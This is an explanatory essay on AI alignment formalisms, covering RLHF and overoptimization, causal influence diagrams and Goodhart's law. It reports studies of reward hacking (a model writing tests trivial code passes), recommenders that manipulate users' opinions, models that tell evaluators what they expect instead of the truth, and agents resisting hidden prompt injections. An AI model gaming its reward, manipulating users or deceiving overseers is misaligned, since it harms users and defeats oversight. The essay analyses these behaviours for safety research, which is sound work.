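# Alignment formalisms that held up, and what distinguished them from those that faded

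## What an alignment formalism is and how to judge whether one held up

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. An alignment formalism is a set of mathematical definitions meant to capture part of that problem, together with the results people have proved or measured using them. Researchers have proposed many formalisms since about 2013. Engineers use some of them to train and check language models, and others have almost no users left.

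One example in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a content recommender meant to benefit its users, shows why formalizing a problem is useful. Levine splits the making of an AI system into five stages: define the behavior, measure it, train, test and deploy. If the recommender's makers leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform, content that makes users angry or addicted scores well because it holds their attention, and the system can fail even if the later stages go smoothly. Formalizing the problem means defining one quantity for benefit, another for time on the platform, and a rule by which the system picks content, then working out when picking content to increase time on the platform reduces benefit. The answer might be a theorem or a curve fitted to data. Either way, other people can check it and, if it fails, look for the assumption that didn't hold.

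A formal definition can also fail to capture the intended idea. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that, after its release, returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

### Why people formalized problems before capable systems existed

Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why MIRI started early. They argued that to trust a powerful system, people need to understand precisely what problem it should solve and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. The first was a theoretical question that people could already work on, while the second had to wait until someone built the systems.

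Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as building a tree of possible moves and backtracking through it. No machine can build the full tree, but without the concept it is hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein granted that work begun so early might prove irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was the larger risk.

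This reasoning also shaped which problems people picked. *MIRI's Approach* explains that the institute looked for problems that would remain unsolvable even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with lots of computing power and very simple goals. Choosing problems this way favors idealized settings far from any machine one could build, and it assumes that safety theory can advance before such machines exist. A reader replying to the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* disagreed, arguing that safety theory and capability have to evolve together and that even a primitive prototype is of immense value for thinking about safety.

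The record of neural networks gives that reader some support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about theory but concedes that engineers train networks with methods found largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. It is optimistic partly because researchers can now record every weight and gradient of a network as it learns, whereas someone writing an alignment formalism in 2014 had no capable language model to measure.

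### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A toy example can illustrate most of the terms that recur in this literature. Suppose a language model is asked to summarize a news article and can produce only two summaries. Summary A is plain and accurate, while Summary B reads better but contains an invented detail.

A *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that a system uses to turn inputs into actions or text. Here it is a pair of probabilities. The *reference policy*, or base policy, is the starting model against which we measure further training. In this example, it gives A and B a 50 percent probability each.

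The *gold reward* is the score that represents what people really want, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, A and B. The gold reward is accuracy, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The proxy, fitted to the opinions of hurried raters, is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. If training shifts the policy from an even split to 10 percent A and 90 percent B, the average proxy reward rises from 0.70 to 0.78 while the average gold reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Outside toy examples, nobody observes the gold reward directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large, fixed model in place of human judges, so that both scores could be measured.

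*KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the trained policy $P = (0.1, 0.9)$ and the reference policy $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$ the sum is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx -0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

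Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy had given summary B a probability of only 1 percent, the divergence of the same trained policy would be about 3.8 nats, because the divergence grows large when the trained policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy put almost none. It is not a true distance, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the original example changes the divergence to 0.511.

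*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method in which these quantities meet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Human labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts the labelers ranked several of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. In the usual setup the probability that a person prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two scores: a gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent.
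3. On about 31,000 further prompts, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to earn a high score from the reward model.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. Labelers preferred answers from a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In the third step developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the system maximizes

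$$r_{\text{proxy}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is the most popular way to restrain the optimization, and most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. In the toy example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy that gives B 90 percent scores 0.78 − 0.18 = 0.60, less than the reference policy's 0.70. Training would settle at about 60 percent for B. The penalty limits how far the model follows the proxy but does not correct the proxy's errors.

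### Descriptive tools and agent designs

A *descriptive tool* is a formalism that people can use to analyze whatever system they have. One example is the curve that Gao et al. fitted to gold reward against KL divergence, which applies to models built for other reasons and doesn't specify how to build one. An *agent design* specifies an ideal agent that real systems are supposed to implement or approximate, such as an agent that accepts a rewritten version of itself only when it can prove certain things about the new version.

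Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) makes a closely related distinction, which it credits to Abram Demski of MIRI. A theory can aim to be good enough to build a safe agent from the ground up, or good enough to predict roughly what an arbitrary agent will do. The paper compares these goals to the logical quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". Building a safe agent requires a theory that covers one system, while predicting arbitrary agents requires a theory that covers every system, including those built by methods nobody understands.

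On that account prediction is the harder job, but a descriptive tool need not predict everything an agent does. It can track a single quantity, such as average reward. People can also test a descriptive tool on whatever systems the industry is training at the time, while an agent design can be tested directly only if somebody builds the agent or something close to it.

### Five tests

"Held up" could mean several things. Simon and colleagues list seven qualities they want in a theory of deep learning, among them that it be predictive, useful and "humble", meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Those are goals for a theory still under construction. For looking back on a formalism that has had some years to prove itself, five tests are more practical:

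1. People other than its authors derive new results with it.
2. Developers use it in training, evaluation or safety decisions.
3. Experiments have confirmed or corrected it.
4. The mathematics persists, and not only the idea or the name.
5. It met the aim its authors stated.

**New results by others.** Checking this requires reading the later papers to see whether a theorem or measurement in them depends on a definition from the original. For example, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias at MIT used the gold reward, the proxy and the KL budget from the 2022 OpenAI paper to study how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question that paper had left open. In their model, the gain grows at most like the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

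Counting citations is much quicker but misleading. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors characterized 17,154 citations, 54 percent of which reflected little or no influence. In the annotated sample of language-processing papers in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), 1,021 of 1,969 citations were background mentions. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, separated scientific papers that merely mention a large AI model from those that use or adapt one, and found that citation counts overstate adoption by 160 percent. The 2020 survey also found that citations that reflected little or no influence were concentrated on lightly cited papers, and influential ones on famous papers. A formalism with few citations has therefore probably had even less influence than one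 would infer from its citation count.

**Use by developers.** Evidence of use comes from training code, technical reports on models and AI companies' safety documents. Use is hard to fake, but it does not show that the mathematics behind a tool is right. An example from outside alignment is Adam, the default algorithm for adjusting a neural network's weights. The 2014 paper that introduced Adam claimed to prove that it converges, but *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi et al., 2019) refuted the claim. Adam has two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which control how slowly the influence of past gradients fades. For any choice with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the standard 0.9 and 0.999, there is a problem on which Adam never converges to the best answer.

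Practitioners kept using Adam anyway, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this worked. The refutation fixes Adam's settings first and then constructs a problem on which they fail. Engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. In that order, with $\beta_2$ large enough, Adam does converge, at least to the neighborhood of a point where the loss is flat. Adam was therefore hugely popular for years despite a faulty proof, while users largely ignored the correct theorem against it because it covered a situation they were not in. An alignment formalism can likewise be widely used despite a faulty proof, or be correct but largely ignored because it doesn't fit its users' situation.

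**Contact with experiments.** The strongest evidence is a prediction made in advance. Gao and his coauthors studied best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and one keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward. From runs with $n$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats from the reference policy, they settled on the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $R$ is the gold reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Only then did they run $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats out, and the formula predicted the result well. Its good fit to the earlier data is much weaker evidence, since they had chosen it by trying out different forms on such data.

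A formalism can pass this test by being corrected as well as confirmed, because an experiment can only correct a formalism that makes definite claims. The test misleads when the experiment tests an easier case than the one claimed. Gao's gold reward was itself a model, so the result is secure for preferences generated by a model and a reasonable guess for human ones. Theorems about agents with unlimited computing power may have no direct experimental test, and then one can only check whether their assumptions hold anywhere.

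**Persistence of the mathematics** means that later work still uses the original equations and definitions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the OpenAI group's formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, to newer training methods that have no separate reward model. The formula fits with half the error of a quadratic curve. That is persistence in a strong sense, although $R$ now stands for how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers instead of the score of a gold reward model. I would guess that in any field it is more common for a phrase from a paper to pass into general use, and for later work to cite the paper for the phrase without using its definitions.

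One test is whether a formalism achieved the aim stated in its founding paper, whatever its defenders said later. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to make aligned systems easier to design, and to have the theory ready before the systems. Other aims are harder to pin down. Rice and Manheim count four arguments for the same body of MIRI work: it is of some incidental use, it reduces confusion about what agents are, it will let someone specify a safe agent precisely, and it will let people predict arbitrary AI systems. Advocates sometimes used more than one of these or left it unclear which they meant. Passing the test means little unless one knows how ambitious the aim was, because almost any competent mathematics is of some incidental use, and perhaps nothing yet written lets people predict arbitrary AI systems.

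### Descent and convergence

When developers now do something that resembles the central idea of an old formalism, they may have taken the idea from it, directly or through other papers (*descent*), or reached it independently (*convergence*). Only descent shows that the formalism changed anything. Convergence is some evidence that the idea was natural, but it also suggests that people would have had the idea anyway.

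It is easy to tell that one paper builds on another when the later paper says so. Ouyang and colleagues state that their method follows two earlier papers on continuing and summarizing text, and they trace RLHF back to work from 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. When a paper is less explicit, the wording around a citation helps. The classification scheme in *SemanticCite* (2025) has one label for works that inspired a research problem and another for works whose methods a paper extends. Either kind of citation suggests that the paper builds on the earlier work, whereas a background mention does not.

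Two lines of work seem to have arrived independently at the square root in the overoptimization formulas. Aouad and colleagues trace it to a 2016 analysis of selection bias in statistics, which arises when an analyst decides what to report after seeing the data. Gao and colleagues used it because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, a point they took from earlier work on RLHF. A missing citation doesn't prove independence, though, because people pick up ideas from talks and colleagues and forget where they heard them.

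### An invented formalism put to the tests

The tests can give different verdicts on the same formalism, as an invented example shows. Imagine that in 2017 two researchers publish a formalism called margin deference. An assistant gives each available action $a$ a proxy reward $\hat r(a)$, which the researchers assume differs from the gold reward $r(a)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The assistant acts alone only if the highest proxy reward exceeds the second highest by at least $2\varepsilon$, and otherwise asks a person. The researchers prove that an assistant following this rule never acts alone on an action with a lower gold reward than an available alternative. The proof takes one line: if $\hat r(a) \ge \hat r(b) + 2\varepsilon$, then $r(a) \ge \hat r(a) - \varepsilon \ge \hat r(b) + \varepsilon \ge r(b)$. Their stated aim is to guarantee this for deployed assistants.

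With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an assistant goes ahead if it scores its two best actions 7.2 and 6.0, but asks if it scores them 7.2 and 6.6.

Nine years later, three outside groups have extended the theorem to sequences of actions and to people who answer unreliably, so margin deference passes the first test. It also passes the second, because a company ships an assistant that asks whenever its two best options score close together. Then an experiment shows that the proxy errors are largest on the actions with the highest proxy rewards. The action with a proxy reward of 7.2 has a true reward of only 5.2, while the alternative's true reward is 6.0, the same as its proxy reward, so the assistant takes the worse action without asking. The experiment has corrected the formalism, so margin deference passes the third test, but its guarantee no longer holds.

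Margin deference gets a mixed result on the fourth test. The theorists still use $2\varepsilon$, but the company chose its threshold by watching how often users got annoyed, and its code contains no $\varepsilon$. It fails the fifth test because no deployed assistant has the guarantee, although the theorem is still true. It may not deserve its pass on the second test either. If the company's engineers got the threshold from the older practice of letting image classifiers abstain when unsure, they reached a similar design independently.

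If the two researchers had said in 2017 that they only wanted to study when asking for help is worthwhile, they would have passed the fifth test with the same history.

### Nine formalisms from 2013 to 2022

The following nine, in order of first appearance, include both descriptive tools and agent designs:

- **2013, tiling agents:** a logical account of when an agent can approve successors that keep its goals and its standards of reasoning.
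- **2016, quantilizers:** agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference policy's actions instead of taking the single best one.
- **2016, assistance games:** games in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows.
- **2016, logical induction:** a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
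- **2018, the taxonomy of Goodhart's law:** a division into four kinds of the ways in which a measure goes bad once people optimize it.
- **2018, debate:** a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge, analyzed with the tools of complexity theory.
- **2019, causal influence diagrams:** graphs from which one can read off what an optimal agent would gain by learning, responding to or influencing.
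- **2019, the power-seeking theorems:** results on when optimal behavior tends to keep many options open.
- **2022, the laws of reward overoptimization:** fitted curves that relate gold reward to KL divergence from the reference policy.

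## Causal influence diagrams for analysing incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows an agent's decision, what the agent knows when it decides, what it optimizes, and the causes and effects that connect them. People can work out from the arrows alone which variables an optimal agent could benefit from learning, responding to or influencing. The diagrams are descriptive and apply equally to a recommender, a grade predictor or a language model.

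Before AI safety was a field, decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when developers train it on a given objective.

### The graph and the model beneath it

A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for a quantity the agent optimizes, and a chance node for any other relevant variable. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, marks something the agent observes before choosing. Much of the information in a diagram is in its missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct influence.

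In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and his utility is how green the grass is.

The graph leaves out all the numbers. A *structural causal influence model* supplies them. It has four parts:

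$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P).$$

The diagram is $\mathcal{G}$, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains one random input for each node. For every node except the decision, $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its random input. $P$ gives the probabilities of the random inputs, which are independent of each other. The agent's policy is the function it adopts for the decision, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes. Once the agent has a policy, every node has a function, so one can calculate what would have happened if some variable had taken a different value.

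### Four criteria

Everitt and his coauthors define four concepts and give each a test that uses only the graph. Two of the tests require trimming the graph first, by deleting the information links from observations that can't help the agent, such as Mr Jones's newspaper.

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Graphical criterion | Variables in the lawn example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent gain by observing X before it decides? | With an arrow added from X to the decision, some path still carries information between X and a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations | Weather, forecast |
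| Response incentive | Do all optimal policies respond to changes in X? | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to the decision | Weather, forecast |
| Value of control | Could the agent gain by setting X as it liked? | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to a utility node | Weather, forecast, grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | The graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node | Grass |

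The first criterion relies on a standard rule called d-separation. A path is open, meaning it can carry information, unless a variable on it blocks it. An observed variable blocks a path that runs through it as a chain or branches out from it as a common cause. A variable where two arrows on the path meet blocks the path unless that variable or one of its effects is observed. The forecast is useful to Mr Jones because an open path leads from it back to the weather and on to the grass.

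Each criterion is *sound and complete*. Soundness means that if the graph fails the criterion, no choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph meets it, at least one choice does, so no test using the graph alone could correctly rule out the incentive in more cases. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, provided the graph is right, but the presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

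The proof for instrumental control incentives has two parts. If no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility node, the decision can't affect utility through X, which proves soundness. To prove completeness, take any path from the decision through X to utility, let each variable on it copy the one before, and set all other variables to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0.

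The four concepts can give different results for the same variable. In another example from the 2021 paper, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the predictor has the school. But the graph admits a response incentive on race, since an accurate predictor responds to the school and the school depends on race. Removing the school from the inputs removes that incentive. Race then has value of information, so a predictor later given access to it would use it.

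### The content recommender, step by step

The paper's main safety example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the system to change the user's opinions so that clicks become easier to get. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts (the decision)
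- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks (the utility)
- posts → clicks

One path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions. The system would do better if it could choose the user's original opinions, so they have value of control. But no path leads from the decision to the original opinions, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them.

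Suppose, for illustration, that a calm user clicks on 30 percent of calm posts and 20 percent of angry ones, but angry posts make the user agitated, and an agitated user clicks on 50 percent of angry posts. The best policy for getting clicks is then to show angry posts. Under the formal definition, the incentive is present if the click rate would change when the system showed the same posts but the user's opinions developed as they would have under a different choice. If the user saw angry posts but stayed calm, the click rate would be 20 percent instead of 50, so the incentive is present.

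The designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, calculated from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility node, and therefore the path that ran through it. In the invented example, calm posts now score 30 and angry ones 20, whatever happens to the user's mood.

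This works only if the new graph is accurate. If developers fit the click model to data from people who had already read a run of angry posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. The paper suggests training the model on posts shown individually.

### How the definitions changed

The current definitions replaced an earlier pair that turned out to capture the wrong idea. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defined an *observation incentive* as a gain from being able to observe a variable, and an *intervention incentive* as a gain from being able to set it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an agent can have these incentives without having the abilities. For example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate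 resignation, even if it cannot bring that about, and a pilot has an observation incentive on altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair.

The 2020 paper therefore added conditions on what the agent can do. A control incentive requires a path from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to utility. A response incentive requires a path from the variable to something the agent observes. The 2021 paper kept the two older concepts under their traditional names, value of information and value of control, and renamed the control incentive an instrumental control incentive.

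The theorems about observation and intervention incentives answered a slightly different question from the one people were asking. Two everyday examples were enough to expose this problem, which did not depend on any theorem being false.

### From analysis to training methods

The predicted-clicks design is a special case of a more general method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt present in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The method deals with parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these parts *delicate*. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. In the graph, this cuts every path from the action to the delicate part.

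In the simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its rewards as if the person stayed on the path, so the short way is worth nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the method removes only the gain from causing the fall.

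A second experiment, which simulated recommenders serving ten types of user whose tastes drift toward whatever they see, was less favourable to the theory. Three versions of the method slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Farquhar and his coauthors conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They say that stability is hard to prove, and that several earlier safety proposals had relied on it without acknowledgement. For effects lasting more than a single time step, experiments also can't in general identify the quantities the method needs, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions.

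The diagrams also appear in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a well-known Google DeepMind paper on training language models. Its method is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps to set up. It optimizes each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. *MONA* compares the diagram for this method with the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, and uses the instrumental control incentive from the 2021 paper to prove that ordinary training gives an agent incentives to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it incentives to control only the current step. The current step includes the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

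In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that trivial code could pass. It earned less measured reward when trained with MONA, but did better on good held-out tests.

The diagrams weren't essential to this result. The argument for short-sighted training is easy to state in words, and the method would run unchanged without the theorem. But the experiments are relevant to the diagram. When the overseer's approval depended on how an action turned out, multi-step hacking could return. In the diagram, that change adds arrows from later states to the approval node, which restores the path that MONA had removed.

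### Diagrams as prompts

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) at the Korean university KAIST have a language model draw a diagram of its own task. The model adds nodes and arrows through PyCID, a Python library from the researchers who developed the diagrams, and a function checks for loops and disconnected parts. The program then puts a text version of the diagram at the start of the agent's prompt and adds an instruction to consider the consequences of the next action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

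On RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 tests with harmful code, an agent running on GPT-4o refused 18 percent of cases with a basic prompt, 31 percent with an existing safety prompt and 47 percent with the diagram. Harmful code achieved its purpose in 70, 54 and 42 percent of cases. On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a phone, the GPT-4o agent refused 80 percent of risky tasks with the diagram, 54 percentage points more than with an existing safety prompt. It resisted 7 of 10 instructions that attackers hid in messages and posts, against 1 of 10 before. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, the gain was 13 points. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and agents did worse on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, partly because many of these resemble the harmful ones.

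None of this tests the four criteria, because the agent never applies them. It reads a list of causes and consequences with labels such as "Privacy Violation" and reasons about them in words, so the method keeps the name and node types of causal influence diagrams but little of their mathematics. Updating the diagram raised the refusal rate on the phone tasks from 37 to 80 percent, so keeping the list current matters a great deal. But that comparison doesn't show whether the arrows matter, since an equally thorough list of risks might have worked as well.

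### An impossibility theorem about honesty

The most ambitious recent use of these diagrams addresses a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed informally in 2021, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a diagram. In its example, a system receives weather measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers never observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

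An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, and *truthful* if it is correct. The developers can reward only answers that match their own best guess, so a system could learn either to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the developers would believe. The paper calls the second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the weather system also reads an instrument that the developers don't see. Throughout training, the developers guess correctly whether the sun was out, so the honest system and the simulator give identical answers and earn identical rewards, and nothing in the training record can distinguish them. During a hot but hazy week after training, the developers infer sunshine from the heat, while the extra instrument shows haze. The honest system answers that the sun wasn't shining, but the simulator answers that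 it was.

The theorem generalizes this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally under the training conditions, then training may produce the simulator. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator.

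These results assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of a variable. The companion theorem also assumes that the decision influences only the reward, and it holds for almost all such diagrams.

The main theorem relies most on the assumption of indifference, which means that a training method may return any optimal agent. It follows almost immediately that it may return a bad one. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, such as those that are easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't settle whether these biases favour honesty. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the system instead of judging its answers. "Impossibility" here means that correct feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, which is useful to have proved but much weaker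 than the title suggests.

### Three objections

People draw the graphs by hand, and a guarantee derived from a wrong graph doesn't carry over to the real system. The usual reply, made in the 2021 paper, is that many of the arrows follow from design choices, since developers know what their system observes and what they reward. That reply is persuasive for the arrows into the decision and the utility node, but much less so for the arrows in between, such as those describing how posts change opinions. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. If two variables move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other, even when the graph admits no incentive on the second. Having a language model draw the graph doesn't solve the problem. In the KAIST experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes in response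 to attackers' hidden instructions.

The criteria also assume optimal behaviour, as the power-seeking theorems do, but trained systems aren't optimal. Carey's team replies that the analysis only needs an agent capable enough to do what helps it reach its goals, and adds that the analysis makes imperfect predictions. On this view, the diagrams should become more accurate as systems improve.

In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic learns to predict reward and an actor learns to choose actions the critic scores highly. Everitt and colleagues, who developed the formalism, concede in their forum post that the actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state of the world, although the single-decision criterion finds none. The criterion misses this because the analysis treats the critic as fixed, while in practice the critic adapts to the actual rewards. This is worse than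 a false alarm, because the absence of a path was supposed to reliably rule out an incentive. The developers suggest using the criterion only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study. That restriction excludes a lot of modern training, in which several parts often learn together.

Finally, the criteria show whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. Training may never find the behaviour that an incentive favours, and behaviour can also appear without an incentive, as the drifting recommender shows. Farquhar and colleagues likewise caution that MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them for other reasons, such as a character it picked up elsewhere in training. The diagrams are best seen as a way to find out which behaviours training rewards, while experiments are needed to find out whether a model learns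 them.

### How much of the use comes from outside

Most of the work on these diagrams comes from the people who started it. The Causal Incentives Working Group, several of whose members have worked at DeepMind, lists 20 papers on its website, and Tom Everitt is an author of 18 of them.

The 2021 paper names six earlier works that used the diagrams. Everitt is an author of three, and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with him, is an author of a fourth. The remaining two are more independent, although an author of one had also written with Everitt.

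Most of the later works also come from people connected to the original group. Everitt is an author of both the path-specific paper and the honesty theorem, and MONA's first author also led the path-specific paper. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the founders, adds a concept for side effects and a formal account of safe shutdown. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the underlying models to economics, with limits on what an agent may choose and a way to join small models into larger ones. Benthall had signed the working group's forum post. Of these six works, counting the KAIST paper, only the KAIST paper clearly comes from outside, and it doesn't use the theorems.

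Other researchers have reached some of the same mathematics. Two papers from 2020 independently proved that the criterion for value of information is complete, and one of them also covered problems with several decisions. Carey's thesis builds on that paper's conditions. This is a real exchange with the wider study of causality, though it concerns value of information, the oldest of the four concepts, which decision analysts have used since the 1960s.

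### The five tests

Causal influence diagrams narrowly pass the test of whether other researchers have used them to produce new results. One group has kept extending the definitions for seven years, but few people unconnected with it have proved anything that depends on the two incentive concepts it introduced.

Causal influence diagrams don't pass the test of use by developers. MONA comes closest, since it is a training method from a leading company and its paper includes a theorem about incentives. But the paper advises against training today's systems with MONA, because the risks it addresses are still limited and it may reduce performance. Publishing research with that advice doesn't count as a training or safety decision.

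Causal influence diagrams have done better in experiments. In the ice cream world, the simulated recommender and MONA's coding task, cutting a causal path changed behaviour in the expected direction. The recommender experiment also showed that "no incentive" does not imply "safe". All three are small, purpose-built settings, and the researchers who built them knew what they hoped to find.

The diagrams do best on persistence, although the KAIST prompts are an exception. The path-specific paper restates the 2021 definitions with their original numbering, MONA's theorem uses the same notion of control, and the 2026 honesty theorem uses the same kind of graph.

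The 2021 paper was meant to provide a common language for analysing incentives, with theorems to support it. It did so for problems with one decision, and its theorems are complete in a sense that few alignment results can match. The theory for several decisions is still unfinished, and the language is used mainly by the group that invented it. The broader hope was that such analysis would contribute to fairer and safer AI systems, but so far it has produced only research prototypes.

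## The four-way taxonomy of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

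Manheim and Garrabrant argued in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people were using "Goodhart's law" to name several different failures. In their setup, a regulator (whoever does the optimizing) cares about a goal $G$ but can see only a proxy $M$, so it selects states of the world where $M$ exceeds some threshold. They describe four ways this can break the relationship between $M$ and $G$.

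### The four variants

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates usually aren't the best players.

Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normal, both with mean 0 and the same variance. Then

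$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\, m = \frac{m}{2}.$$

The goal and the noise have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the proxy score. A score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and a score of 3 predicts 1.5. The regulator should still pick the highest score, but should expect a goal value of only half that much. Halving every score corrects the estimate, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat.

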